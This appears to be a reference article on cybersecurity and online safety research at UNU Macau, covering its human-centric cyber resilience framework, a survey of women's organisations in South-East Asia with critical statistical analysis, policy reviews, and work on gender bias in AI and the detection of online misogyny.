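# Cybersecurity and Online Safety Research at the United Nations University Institute in Macau

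## The institute and how it approaches online safety

The United Nations University Institute in Macau, or UNU Macau, is a research and training institute for digital technology and sustainable development. Its parent, the United Nations University, is based in Tokyo and runs 13 institutes in 12 countries. Since about 2020, some UNU Macau staff have worked on online safety, studying how people and organisations with little money and few technical staff can protect themselves against hacking, fraud, harassment and data loss. They have worked mainly in Asia and the Pacific. Their most fully documented work is a partnership with UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, that focuses on women's organisations and women human rights defenders in South-East Asia.

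In a one-page profile, UNU Macau (2026) names responsible artificial intelligence, gender and technology, digital health and wellbeing, and participatory modelling among its current focus areas. Cybersecurity is not one of its top priorities. The recent studies of online safety fit most easily under gender and technology, which helps explain whom they are about.

### From software engineering to sustainable development

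The institute began with a narrower purpose. Two studies between 1987 and 1989 made the case for a UN institute on computing in developing countries, and the university's council founded the International Institute for Software Technology, UNU-IIST, on 12 March 1991. It opened in July 1992 in Macau, then under Portuguese administration, and its anniversaries are now counted from that year. As Sofia Jesus (2023) recounts in the institute's anniversary book, the first director, the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner, brought in young engineers from Asia, South America and Eastern Europe. The engineers spent a year or more in Macau building working systems, including software for dispatching trains on Chinese railways. From 2004 a second group trained officials in electronic government, and in 2014 that group became a separate UNU institute in Guimarães, Portugal.

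In 2015 the university turned what remained in Macau into the Institute on Computing and Society, UNU-CS. Its director, Michael Best, planned research labs on peace, gender and small-scale data. That name lasted about three years. The present name already appears in UNU Macau's *Temporary Relocation*, a notice of an office move on 5 November 2018. According to UNU Macau's profile page *Jingbo Huang*, the current director has led the institute since the same year. The first line of UNU Macau's *Digital Technologies for Sustainable Development*, the institute's description of itself, still uses the oldest name, but the mandate below it is different. The institute now does research for policymakers, runs training and holds conferences to support the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

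### The projects, the people and the money

The institute's online safety work grew partly out of Typhoon Hato, which struck Macau in August 2017. Mamello Thinyane, a computer scientist from Lesotho who had joined the institute in July 2016, was then building a system to manage services for homeless people at Caritas Macau, a Catholic charity. The charity lost much of its data in the storm. Thinyane said in the Macao News article *Mamello Thinyane* that this experience helped motivate a new project, Smart Citizen Cyber Resilience, which Macau's Science and Technology Development Fund paid for.

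The project was under way by August 2020. Thinyane led it, and Debora Christine, a research assistant, co-wrote much of its output. The team reviewed the national cybersecurity strategies of about 14 states in Asia and the Pacific. It also studied Macau's civil society organisations, meaning non-governmental, non-commercial bodies that provide services, support or advocacy, and ran workshops for them from 1 December 2020.

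The second project is part of Women, Peace and Cybersecurity, a UN Women programme that ran from 2021 to 2023. The governments of Australia and the Republic of Korea funded the programme, according to Cybil Portal's *Women, Peace and Cybersecurity*, an entry in a public repository of cybersecurity projects. The programme covered South-East Asia, with national activities in the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. It aimed to advance the Women, Peace and Security agenda, a set of UN Security Council resolutions on the protection of women and their part in decisions about peace and security.

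UN Women's *Cybersecurity Threats, Vulnerabilities and Resilience Among Women Human Rights Defenders* links cybersecurity to the women, peace and security agenda because the agenda depends on women's organisations and women human rights defenders, who increasingly rely on digital tools to carry it out. A women's organisation here means a civil society organisation that advocates for women and girls or mainly serves them. The project took its definition of a woman human rights defender from the UN's human rights office. The definition covers women and girls working on any human rights issue, and people of any gender who work for women's rights.

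Jaimee Stuart led the institute's share of this work, which the anniversary book lists under 2022. UNU Macau's *Cyber Resilience among Women CSOs and Women Human Right Defenders* (2023) names Cara Antonaccio and Arthit Suriyawongkul as members of the team, along with Thinyane, who worked on both projects and had by then moved to the University of South Australia. The team planned surveys, interviews and a "cyber audit" covering technical weaknesses, how staff used their devices, and their organisations' rules for protecting data. A survey report followed in 2024, and UNU Macau announced training manuals for the same groups on 10 June 2025.

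UN Women planned from the start to use the programme's results in advocacy to influence policy elsewhere in the region. This is a reason to look closely at who answered the surveys and how the team recruited them, though it does not make the findings wrong.

Stuart and Thinyane later wrote a chapter on gender divides in cybersecurity for a 2025 report by the EQUALS Global Partnership, a group working on the digital gender gap. Two short research briefs followed in July 2026. *Who Targets Civil Society and Why?* (Piccinelli and Stuart, 2026), published on 1 July, is about the people behind attacks on civil society organisations. *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny* (Mangurkar and Stuart, 2026), published on 9 July, compares how social scientists and computer scientists define hostility to women online. Stuart was by then the institute's acting head of research.

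### What conventional cybersecurity protects

Security specialists usually describe their aim as confidentiality, integrity and availability, or "the CIA triad". Thinyane and Christine explained the triad in their Macau Daily Times article *The CIA will not keep us safe online* (2020). Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data. It failed when attackers stole details from three billion Yahoo accounts, in what Thinyane and Christine call the largest breach ever reported. Integrity means that the data has not been altered or corrupted, whether by an attacker who hides malicious code in a document or by a failing disk. Availability means that owners can get their data when they need it, which ransomware prevents by encrypting a victim's files until the victim pays.

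Thinyane, Christine and their colleagues had four reasons for finding this too narrow, spread over several publications.

The article lists more than 100 types of online threat to individuals, fewer than 40% of which are directly connected with the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. About a third are social, such as cyberbullying, stalking and scams. Others, such as misinformation, affect what people believe. The percentage counts types of threat rather than incidents, so it does not show how often each occurs, and it would change if malware were split into more varieties. The boundary is also blurred, since the article treats tricking someone out of a password as an attack on the triad but puts online scams among the social threats. The list does show that the triad leaves out many things that people recognise as harms.

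A related complaint is that the triad starts from an inventory of equipment and information. UNU Macau's *Smart Citizen Cyber Resilience Ontology*, a formal vocabulary that both people and software can use, starts from whatever a person relies on to live and work online. That includes devices and data, but also identity, personal abilities and relationships.

The ontology paper argues that governments and companies have written most cybersecurity frameworks with critical infrastructure and profit-making firms in mind. *Enhancing the Cyber Resilience of Macau CSOs through Capacity Building* (Christine and Un, 2020) pointed out that Macau's cybersecurity law did not then treat civil society organisations as operators of critical infrastructure, although vulnerable people relied on them every day and Caritas used computer systems to get medicines to patients on time. In the later work in South-East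 Asia, Piccinelli and Stuart write that several governments there have used cybercrime laws, surveillance and disinformation against civil society. Frameworks that assume the state is the protector therefore offer little to organisations under state surveillance.

The remaining reason is that risk spreads from one sector to another. Thinyane told Jesus that "a society can only be as cyber resilient as its weakest links", and that securing each bank or ministry separately does not account for this spread. The point holds for organisations that deal with each other. An attacker who hacks a charity's mailbox, for example, can use it to send convincing false invoices to the charity's donors and partners. The quotation is too strong if taken literally, because a charity's poor passwords do not make an unconnected bank easier to attack.

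Thinyane and Christine grant that the triad serves businesses well, and the institute and its partners taught it to managers at the first Macau workshop. Caritas's loss of data in the typhoon, which prompted the project, was a failure of availability. The institute proposes keeping the triad as one part of human-centric cybersecurity, an approach that treats people's safety and rights as the aim of security, and protecting devices and networks as a means to it.

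### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities and resilience

Four terms carry the approach, and each is wider than its counterpart in a technical manual.

An asset is something of value that an attack or accident could damage. The ontology uses "resources" instead because specialists tend to take "assets" to mean hardware, software and data.

A cyber threat is an adverse event that can cause harm through technology, from malware to online harassment. The ontology also describes threats as "unfreedoms", a term that goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, whose capabilities approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. On this view, the harm in a threat is what the person can no longer do. In Sen's approach, how much people benefit from the same resource also depends on their abilities, their society and their surroundings, so two women with identical phones may not be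 equally safe.

A cyber vulnerability is a technical or human weakness that makes a threat more likely to succeed or more harmful. The ontology divides vulnerabilities into digital (in software, data and connections), physical (in equipment) and individual (in a person's attributes and situation). Individual vulnerabilities need careful handling because the obvious fix may give attackers what they want, as when a campaigner whose public profile makes her vulnerable responds by saying less in public.

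Cyber resilience is the ability to prevent, respond to and recover from threats while continuing to work. It is based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. The ontology divides it into four phases: preparing for threats, absorbing the first impact, recovering what was lost, and adapting to be better placed than before.

An invented case illustrates the terms. An activist runs a helpline for a small women's organisation that cannot afford to give her a work phone, so she keeps its files on her own, including the names and addresses of women who have reported violence. After she speaks on television, strangers flood her accounts with abuse and threats. A few days later, she opens what looks like a message from a supportive journalist, types her password into a fake login page, and loses control of her email and the files stored with it.

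The assets include the phone, the accounts, the files, her reputation, the callers' trust in the helpline, and the safety of the women in the files. She faces at least two threats, the harassment and the theft of her password, and will face a third if the thief publishes what he found. Some of her vulnerabilities are digital, since she used one password for everything and had no second login step. Another is physical, because the phone holds the only copy of some records. Her situation also makes her vulnerable, as she is well known and exhausted, and a kind message from a stranger is hard to resist after a week of abuse. Her employer has no rule about client records on personal phones.

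If she and her colleagues had prepared, they would have kept the files in a separate account with a backup. To absorb the attack, someone locks the email account, a colleague takes over her social media so that she does not have to read the abuse, and the organisation warns the women whose names were in the files. To recover, they restore the records, reopen the helpline and get her some support. To adapt, they might buy a cheap second phone and agree on a plan for the next time one of them appears on television.

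A technician with a device-centred view would do useful work by resetting the password and checking the phone for malware, and would then close the case. But the phone may well be clean, since the activist typed in the password herself, and it might not be on the organisation's equipment list. The harassment breaks none of the triad's three goals, because the abusive messages arrived intact and on time on a working device. The technician would also have no reason to connect the abuse with the false login page, though the abuse made the page more likely to work. The women in the files may be in the most danger, though nobody attacked their devices. Security logs also won't record it if the activist gives up the helpline.

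### The price of a broad definition

Piccinelli and Stuart count hacking, malware, phishing, trolling, harassment and disinformation all as cyber threats, which makes the institute's figures harder to interpret. There is a case for grouping them, because one attacker may use several to the same end. Someone who wants to silence a campaigner can steal her data or insult her until she stops. But a combined total can hide large differences in the help organisations need. For example, two organisations might each report 50 cyber threats in a year, where one had 48 insulting comments and two suspicious emails, and the other had 50 suspicious emails, three of which led to the loss of an account. The share of organisations that have met "at least one cyber threat" has a similar weakness, since anyone with an email address receives phishing messages. Breakdowns by type are more useful than either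 figure.

Including insults and false information in the definition of cyber threats may also carry a legal risk. If that definition became law, governments that already use cybercrime laws against their critics could have more grounds to prosecute them.

The definition has also shifted between publications. In the ontology a threat is a potential event, while Piccinelli and Stuart's 2026 brief refers to incidents that organisations face daily, monthly or yearly, so a count could refer to what people fear or to what has happened to them. Typhoon Hato was a cyber incident under the ontology, which includes natural events, but not under the brief, whose wording assumes a perpetrator who benefits.

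## Surveys and interviews with women's organisations in South-East Asia

The main evidence from the institute's partnership with UN Women is a survey of 80 people working in civil society organisations and interviews with 21 women human rights defenders. Jaimee Stuart's team conducted both in six South-East Asian countries between February and May 2023. UN Women and the institute published Stuart's report in May 2024. Its headline claim is that women's organisations are attacked more than other civil society organisations. The survey provides some evidence of this for online harassment, but very little for cyber threats in general.

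### Who took part

More than 150 people opened the survey, and Stuart analysed the answers of 80 of them. Of these, 56 worked for women's organisations and 24 for general organisations, meaning civil society organisations without a particular focus on women and girls.

The team used purposive sampling, choosing people who fit the subject of the study, and snowball sampling, asking participants to pass the invitation on to people they know. Names could not be drawn at random because nobody has a complete list of women's organisations in the region. Snowball sampling also helps because a defender who has been hacked or threatened is unlikely to answer questions from a stranger, and an introduction from a colleague may be the only way to reach her.

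When people forward a survey to others they know, several responses may describe the same abuse, because people who know each other often share a cause, a funder and enemies. For example, if a member of a campaign that attracted a wave of abuse forwards the survey to four allies who worked on it, all five may report that same wave. People who have been attacked also have more reason to finish a long survey about attacks. The proportion of respondents who report some kind of abuse is therefore not a reliable estimate of the proportion of the region's women's organisations that have suffered it.

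Comparing the two groups is somewhat safer, since a bias that raises both figures equally does not change the gap between them. But the bias may differ between the groups. A general organisation that hears of the survey from a women's organisation probably does some gender work too, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. On the other hand, a UN Women study may have appealed most to women's organisations with bad experiences to report, which would exaggerate the difference.

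Eight of the survey respondents were from Myanmar, but none of the interviewees were. The military had seized power there two years earlier, and defenders probably faced some of the worst risks in the region. The interviews cannot show how those risks differed from the ones defenders in other countries described.

### What they reported

The table gives the main comparisons. The first two rows are average scores on a five-point frequency scale, and the others are percentages of respondents. The intervals in the last column are in percentage points. They are this reference's own calculations and assume that all 80 people answered each question.

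| Measure | Women's organisations | General organisations | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency of online harassment | 2.56 | 1.86 | not calculated |
| Frequency of phishing | 2.34 | 2.57 | not calculated |
| False information spread about the respondent | 47% | 19% | +8 to +48 |
| Sexist hate speech | 24% | 35% | −33 to +11 |
| Organisation has formal security policies | 55% | 42% | −11 to +37 |
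| Someone to help with security problems | 48% | 65% | −40 to +6 |

Women's organisations reported more harassment, but general organisations reported slightly more phishing. This may be because criminals send most phishing messages in bulk to any address they can find, whereas harassers usually pick a target because of who she is or what she has said. The phishing result still counts against the broad claim that women's organisations face more of every kind of cyber threat.

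All four averages are below the scale's midpoint, but they need careful interpretation. Averaging treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step between the two highest answers may represent far more incidents than the step between the two lowest. An average of 2.56 could also describe either a group in which almost everyone experiences harassment occasionally or one in which a few people experience it constantly and most hardly ever do, and these groups would need different help.

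In the interviews, defenders described intruders disrupting their online events, impostors setting up pages in their names or those of their organisations, and people withdrawing from activism. The interviews do not measure how common these problems are, but they show consequences that a frequency score misses. For example, an impostor page might count as one incident, but if it asks for donations, supporters may lose money and stop trusting the real organisation, even though its own accounts were never hacked.

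The survey may also have missed the people most badly affected, because someone who has closed her accounts and left her organisation is hard to find through a chain of active colleagues. The figures could therefore understate the harm even if they overstate how often attacks happen.

### Are women's organisations attacked more?

Stuart ran no significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The smaller group had only 24 people, so chance could produce a sizeable gap. If three more respondents from general organisations had reported formal security policies, the gap on that question would have nearly disappeared.

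The gap in false information, 47% against 19%, is the strongest evidence for the headline claim. By this reference's own calculation, using the standard method for comparing two percentages, the 95% interval for the 28-point gap runs from about 8 to 48 points. The true difference could therefore be small or very large, but the interval excludes zero.

Even this interval is a little too narrow. No whole number of people out of 24 comes to 19%, so some respondents probably skipped the question, and a smaller group would widen the interval. The formula also assumes a random sample, which this was not.

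The gap is also the largest of about twenty that can be compared using the report. If the two groups were the same, a gap this strong on a single question chosen in advance would appear by chance in about two surveys out of a hundred. With twenty unrelated questions, the chance of at least one such gap is about three in ten. The survey's questions overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but the largest gap is still likely to shrink in a repeat study. When the interval is widened to allow for twenty comparisons, it includes zero.

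Two results point the other way. Staff of general organisations reported more sexist hate speech (35% against 24%), and men reported more often than women that intimate images of them had been shared without consent (29% against 9%). Neither result is firm, because the sample is small. Even if half the respondents had been men, 29% of them would be about a dozen people. But the false-information result comes from the same sample, so it would be inconsistent to accept it while attributing these two to the sample's size.

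The institute's claim is partly about the kind of abuse women's organisations face. In the introduction to their 2026 brief, Piccinelli and Stuart cite a recent project in the region in which women's organisations experienced gendered and sexualised harassment, trolling, impersonation and doxing (publishing someone's private details) at higher rates than general organisations. If that project is the 2023 survey, its hate-speech figures are an exception to this pattern.

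Women's organisations may attract abuse because they work on gender or because they campaign in public, and a larger sample would not settle which of these explains the difference between the groups. Min Yang and Stuart studied how civil society organisations in the region promote the women, peace and security agenda on social media. According to UNU Macau's summary, they found that organisations used images and storytelling to amplify women's voices, and encountered gender-based violence and misinformation online. An organisation that posts every day is more exposed to attack than one that runs a clinic with little publicity. To separate the effect of gender from that of visibility, researchers would need to compare women's organisations with equally outspoken groups, such as environmental or land-rights campaigners.

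Still, the harassment result fits international research, cited by Piccinelli and Stuart, in which women journalists, politicians and defenders suffer online violence disproportionately. Someone who already finds that research convincing can reasonably take the survey as modest further evidence, but the survey alone would not persuade a sceptic.

### Policies, help and confidence

Women's organisations were more likely to have formal security policies (55% against 42%) but less likely to have someone to help with security problems (48% against 65%). Both gaps could be due to chance. If they are real, they suggest that many women's organisations have written rules but nobody to put them into practice, such as someone who can recover a stolen account after staff report it.

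Stuart and Thinyane described a similar mismatch in a case study of women's organisations for the 2025 EQUALS report. According to UNU Macau's summary, more than half of the organisations surveyed had basic measures such as staff training and a procedure for reporting incidents, but fewer than half felt confident that they could recover from an attack. That lack of confidence may be realistic, especially for organisations that have never tried to restore their files from a backup.

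The 2024 report also measured digital self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to use and manage digital technology safely. People with more of this confidence tended to report safer habits, though there were many exceptions. The correlation between self-efficacy and secure behaviour was .48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The two measures therefore share about 23% of their variation (.48 squared). If all 80 people answered, the 95% interval is roughly .29 to .63 (this reference's own calculation), so the relationship is unlikely to be a chance result of the small sample.

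The correlation does not show that making people more confident would make them safer, although this may be true. Safe habits could instead make people confident, as when someone has used a password manager for a year without trouble. A third factor could also produce both. For example, an employer with a good technician might give staff safer settings and the feeling that they know what they are doing.

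Part of the correlation may come from the questionnaire, because the same people rated their confidence and described their behaviour. Anyone inclined to present themselves well could do so in both answers. The cyber audit that UNU Macau included in the project could show whether people who say they install updates have actually done so.

Confidence can also do harm, because a person who is sure she can spot a fake login page may stop checking web addresses. To find out whether raising confidence helps, researchers would have to raise it in one group but not in another, then compare how the two groups behave, perhaps by sending both harmless test phishing messages a few months later. The institute's training, which is based on these findings, needs this kind of evidence, which a single survey cannot provide.

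### Who attacks, and why

The 2023 survey mainly covered what happened to organisations and how prepared they were. In their July 2026 brief, Piccinelli and Stuart examine the perpetrators and their motives "as understood by CSOs themselves". They report that civil society organisations (CSOs) in South-East Asia, including women's organisations, face threats driven by ideological opposition, state actors and financial motives.

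This list mixes motives, such as ideological opposition and money, with a type of perpetrator, the state actor. State actors may act out of ideology or for some other reason. If an official pays people to insult a feminist group, the attack belongs under two headings. Anyone counting attacks would need to record the suspected attacker separately from the suspected motive.

Victims' beliefs about who attacked them also differ from technical attribution, which means tracing an attack to whoever carried it out. An investigator might examine the route an email took, find out who registered the address of a fake login page, or compare malware with code from earlier attacks. Even good investigators can often show only that the same unknown group was behind several attacks. Identifying the person or government responsible usually takes other evidence, such as leaked documents or a mistake by the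 attacker.

Victims know some things that a technician does not, such as which speech or court case came just before the abuse began and who had threatened them in person. They can also often judge the motive from the attack itself, since a ransom note shows that the attacker wants money and a stream of misogynistic comments is plainly hostile. Identifying the attacker is much harder, because a paid troll and a sincere opponent can write the same insult, and a phishing message that steals a password may come from a fraudster or an intelligence service. Well-made spyware is designed to go unnoticed, so victims will tend to undercount the attackers who are best at hiding.

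Piccinelli and Stuart argue that these perceptions matter because they affect how organisations understand and respond to risk. This seems right even when the perceptions are wrong. A defender who thinks the police hacked her will not report the hack to them. If the culprit was an ordinary criminal, she loses whatever help the police might have given. The opposite mistake is to take a state-backed phishing message for spam and delete it without warning colleagues who received the same one.

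Better records would help with both mistakes. UN Women recommends platforms for monitoring and reporting cyberattacks, with protection for the privacy and security of the information collected. If several organisations reported the same fake login address, a technician could connect attacks that each victim had thought were isolated. Such a platform would be an attractive target because it would hold a list of defenders and their weak points. Organisations would also have to trust whoever ran it more than they trust their governments.

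Stuart worked on both the survey and the brief, so the brief is not an independent check on the survey. If the brief draws on the same people who answered in 2023, it has the same sampling limits, and its account of attackers would describe the region as it was that year.

### Defenders in other countries

More independent evidence comes from a study for the Association for Progressive Communications, an international digital rights network. *Online challenges, offline realities* (Córdova-Páez, 2025) drew on about ten in-depth interviews and a focus group discussion in each of six countries: Brazil, Ecuador, India, the Philippines, Uganda and Tanzania. Only the Philippines is in South-East Asia. The interviewees included digital rights experts as well as defenders. Local researchers found the participants and conducted some interviews by phone to include Indigenous and rural defenders in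 remote areas.

The study supports the institute's account of what the abuse is like. Defenders described attacks on their gender, bodies and sexuality, and smear campaigns and doxing that led to physical threats, arrests and assassination attempts. These accounts link online abuse to offline danger more strongly than the survey's frequency scores could. But the study had no comparison group of men or general organisations, so it cannot show that women are attacked more. Córdova-Páez does not claim that the findings apply across the Global South, and the network chose countries partly because it had strong partners there.

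The Philippine material is useful for understanding the state's role because much of it concerns laws, which clearly come from the state. The country's Cybercrime Prevention Act raises the penalty for libel committed online to between six and twelve years in prison, and Córdova-Páez reports that cases under it have silenced defenders and journalists critical of the government. The Safe Spaces Act makes online harassment a crime, including cyberstalking and sharing intimate images without consent. According to Córdova-Páez, the authorities use cyber laws more often to suppress activism than to protect targets of online violence. A defender with a good legal case against her harasser may therefore still have good reason to hesitate before going to the police.

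*Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Baigh and Quilty, 2026) suggests a different reason for victims' silence. The study surveyed practitioners in nine Pacific Island countries about harm done through digital tools to people because of their gender or sexuality. The rates and types of victimisation were similar to those in other countries, but practitioners thought that cultural and religious norms, gender roles and social expectations kept victims from seeking help or telling anyone. These are the views of practitioners, who mostly see the people who do come forward.

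If similar pressures exist in South-East Asia, they could affect answers to a questionnaire as well as reports to the police. They might also explain the survey's odd result on intimate images, since women may have had more to lose than men by admitting that it had happened to them. However, a few unusual answers could equally explain the result. A larger survey would have to ask the question in a way that women felt safe answering.

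## Policy reviews and research on artificial intelligence

Institute staff have also studied online safety by reviewing policy documents and academic papers. Such reviews can expose gaps in policy and clarify confused categories, but they cannot show how often harm occurs or whether a policy works. They also depend heavily on definitions, because a reviewer who searches for one word will miss the same idea under another name. Software that screens posts for abuse has a similar weakness.

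### National cybersecurity strategies

The earliest review came out of the Macau project on cyber resilience. *Co-Production of Cyber Resilience in Asia and the Pacific*, an abridged preliminary report that Thinyane and Christine published in May 2020, examined the national cybersecurity strategies of 14 countries. The full version is the United Nations University's *Cyber Resilience in Asia-Pacific, A Review of National Cybersecurity Strategies*.

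Thinyane and Christine chose countries that differed on three international indices of cybersecurity commitment, cybersecurity maturity and human development. The sample ranges from Afghanistan and Vanuatu to Japan and Singapore, but eight countries were rated high for commitment and only two low. It also excludes countries without a strategy, which made up almost half the states in the region according to Christine (2020) in *Cyber Resilience of Countries in Asia-Pacific*.

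The review examined whether civil society helped write each strategy, how far the strategy includes resilience, whether it treats security as a job for the whole of society, and what roles and channels it gives to citizens, communities and non-profit groups. The preliminary report doesn't include coding rules or the number of people who read each strategy. It gives many results as "several countries" or "few countries", so another team could not easily repeat the review and compare results.

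Thinyane and Christine first had to define "resilience", which has different meanings in different fields. For a network engineer it means keeping up an acceptable service despite faults, and for a government it may mean recovering quickly from an emergency. They defined cyber resilience as a capacity for "positive adaptation" that lets people, organisations and countries achieve what they want from technology despite serious adverse events. By this definition, a charity whose staff are too frightened to log in is not resilient, even if its server stays up and an engineer would consider the network resilient.

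Most of the 14 governments used the word "resilience", but few explained what it would require in practice. Malaysia, Japan and South Korea planned for continuity without using the word, so relying on a keyword search would have underrated them. Japan expected operators of critical infrastructure to identify the services they must keep running and treat those as their "missions". The Philippines and Singapore gave the fullest descriptions of what a resilient cyberspace would look like.

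According to the abstract of the full review, countries with more mature cybersecurity described resilience in a more nuanced way. The reason cannot be determined from this sample, because the six countries with high maturity ratings (Australia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea) are also the six with very high human development. Christine singled out the strategies of the same six as the most systematic and detailed. Their governments may write better strategies because they know more about cybersecurity, or because they can afford to hire more people to write them. The comparison is also partly circular, because having a national strategy counts towards a country's score on the index of commitment.

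All 14 strategies describe cybersecurity as a shared duty, but none mentions civil society taking part in the drafting. Some countries with less mature cybersecurity gave civil society clearer ways to take part than richer countries did. Vanuatu, which rated low for both commitment and maturity, encouraged non-profit groups to join its national steering committee, and Bangladesh encouraged them to help evaluate its cybercrime law. Several governments named women as a vulnerable group, but the only protective measures that Thinyane and Christine attribute to particular countries are for children.

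However, a strategy is a statement of intent. Officials may consult charities without recording it, or offer them a seat on a committee that never meets. Afghanistan's strategy was in the sample, and the Taliban took power 15 months after the preliminary report came out. A researcher would have to read the minutes of Vanuatu's committee or talk to its members to find out whether it gave anyone a say.

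*The missing link*, by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), reviewed 37 national and regional action plans on the Women, Peace and Security agenda and found that most referred to cyber issues minimally, if at all. Officials who write cybersecurity strategies similarly tend to leave out women's organisations.

### Gender in the assessment of risk

In their main chapter of the 2025 report by the EQUALS partnership, Stuart and Thinyane use Sen's capabilities approach to examine how women's position in society affects their security online. According to UNU Macau's summary, they conclude that women face higher risks of technology-facilitated gender-based violence but hold few leadership posts in cybersecurity. They call for risk assessments that consider a person's social and institutional surroundings as well as their devices.

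A simple risk assessment multiplies how likely an event is by how much damage it would do. If an app leaks its users' locations, the damage to most of them is slight, so an average over all users will produce a low score. But the same leak could be fatal for a woman hiding from a violent former partner, and he has a reason to look for it. An assessor who scores the risk to people in her position separately will rank the flaw much higher, which is a good case for assessing risk by group. The chapter's point about leadership is harder to turn into a prediction, because women's higher risk and their absence from senior posts could both be true without one causing the other.

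The institute also contributed two case studies, one on social media and peacebuilding and one on the cyber resilience of women's organisations. The second draws on survey answers. In its summary, UNU Macau calls the organisations "women-led", which describes who runs them rather than whether they work for women.

None of this is an outside check on the institute's work. The United Nations University helped found the partnership, and 12 of the 20 reviewers listed in the partnership's report also wrote parts of it (EQUALS, 2025). One of the 12 is Min Yang, a co-author of the institute's peacebuilding case study.

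### Artificial intelligence, peace and conflict

The institute's research on online safety and its research on AI overlap most directly in two reports that it released with UN Women on 21 May 2024: the survey report on women's organisations and defenders, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda in South-East Asia*. In *New UN Research Reveals Impact of AI and Cybersecurity*, Stuart and Fournier-Tombs (2024) presented the two reports as parts of one inquiry and hoped they would contribute to global debate on AI governance.

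The AI report is a conceptual study. The project's web page, *Gendered implications of Artificial Intelligence* (UNU Macau, 2022), says the project was planned to run from 22 September 2022 to 31 August 2023 and to cover the applications of AI, their risks for women and possible solutions. The researchers sorted uses of AI into three classes (AI for peace, neutral AI and AI for conflict) and considered good and bad effects in each.

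They also distinguished four kinds of gender bias: discrimination, stereotyping, exclusion and insecurity. The following examples are hypothetical. A loan-scoring program discriminates if it marks women down for career breaks. An image generator stereotypes if it draws every peace negotiator as a man. A system that predicts unrest from social media posts excludes women in districts where few of them are online. A tool that makes fake sexual images of a politician creates insecurity.

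Insecurity is a slightly odd item in a list of biases. Developers could often reduce discrimination, stereotyping and exclusion with better data or design, but the fake-image tool may work exactly as its maker intended. The politician therefore needs limits on who can use the tool and for what, or a quick way to have the images taken down, rather than more balanced training data.

Stuart and Fournier-Tombs mention tracking human rights abuses as a use of AI for peace. A monitoring group could, for example, use software to search thousands of phone videos for attacks on villages. This could save months of work, but if men own most of the phones, the group will have less evidence of abuses that only women saw.

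Neutral AI, such as the ranking system on a social media platform, has no purpose related to peace or war but may affect both. Mangurkar and Stuart explain in their brief on misogyny that inflammatory posts provoke both supporters and critics, and a system that rewards engagement then shows the posts to more people. An insult to a woman standing for election can therefore spread further because her defenders replied to it.

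Military uses fall under "AI for conflict". In a hypothetical example, an army trains software to identify fighters in drone footage, using past footage in which nearly all the fighters were men. The software could then mark male farmers as fighters and overlook armed women. Gender bias can therefore endanger men as well.

Sorting AI by purpose helps a policymaker decide which ministry or company to approach, but the same tool can move between classes. Software that matches faces in video can help to identify the soldiers who attacked a march, or the women who took part in it. The label "neutral" describes the developer's intent and does not predict a tool's effects. Many of the region's women's organisations probably meet AI mostly through tools in the neutral class. The report accordingly recommends reducing the risks from existing systems, above all on social media but also in chatbots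 and phone apps, and building new tools to support peace efforts that include women.

The classification is less dated than an account of AI's capabilities from those years would be. Chatbots, for example, came into wide use only after the project began. But the classification does not show how common each bias is in South-East Asia or which does the most harm.

Much of the institute's other work on AI is less closely related to online safety. *Gender-Sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia* is a UNU Macau report to the regional office of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. In 2025 the institute announced an AI conference on "an equitable digital future", ran a workshop for diplomats in Hong Kong and reported on AI training for diplomats and Chinese government officials. Among UNU Macau's announcements from those months, only the one for the training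 manuals mentions AI and cybersecurity together.

### Two definitions of online misogyny

In their July 2026 brief, Mangurkar and Stuart discuss the automatic detection of misogynistic posts, a use of AI that could protect women. They argue that detection works less well than it could because computer scientists and social scientists define misogyny differently. Both groups use the word for hostility, contempt or hatred towards women, but they differ on what it covers.

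Computer scientists usually define misogyny by features a program can find in text, such as slurs, insults and threats. One widely cited scheme, by Anzovino and colleagues, has five categories: discrediting women, stereotyping and objectifying them, sexual harassment and threats, asserting dominance, and derailing a conversation. Many social scientists define misogyny by what it does. The philosopher Kate Manne, for instance, separates sexism, the beliefs that justify men's higher position, from misogyny, which enforces that position by punishing women who don't conform.

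Suppose a woman announces that she is running for mayor and a stranger replies, "Who is looking after your children?" The reply contains no slur or threat, but on Manne's account it may well be misogynistic because it implies that she belongs at home. Fifty such replies in an evening could persuade her to withdraw. A program designed to detect explicit abuse would probably miss them all, and it might flag the candidate herself if she quoted a slur that someone had sent her.

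### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one that detects misogyny, researchers collect several thousand posts and write a guide to what counts as misogyny. Annotators label each post as misogynistic or not. The program turns the posts into numbers, scores each one, compares its scores with the annotators' labels and adjusts its settings to reduce the errors. After many rounds, the researchers test it on labelled posts they had set aside and choose the score above which it will flag a post.

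Such a program learns to reproduce the annotators' labels, so if their guide left out sarcasm, it is not trained to label sarcasm as abuse. A large language model can work from a written definition instead of thousands of labels, but researchers still need labelled posts to check its answers, so the choice of definition matters there too.

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier performs. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misogynistic, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of all misogynistic posts that the classifier flags, so low recall means it misses a lot of abuse.

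In an example with invented numbers, a classifier screens 1,000 posts and flags 70. Under a narrow definition, which covers only explicit abuse, 60 of the 1,000 posts are misogynistic. A broad definition adds 40 posts with subtler abuse, for a total of 100. Of the flagged posts, 54 contain explicit abuse, 4 contain subtler abuse and 12 are harmless.

| Invented example | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
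|---|---:|---:|
| Misogynistic posts | 60 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 54 | 58 |
| False alarms | 16 | 12 |
| Missed | 6 | 42 |
| Precision | 54/70 = 77% | 58/70 = 83% |
| Recall | 54/60 = 90% | 58/100 = 58% |

Both columns describe the same program and the same posts. A developer who tests against the narrow labels can truthfully report that the program catches 90% of misogyny, but under the broad definition it misses 42 of 100 misogynistic posts. The narrow definition also counts the four subtle posts it catches as false alarms, which lowers its score.

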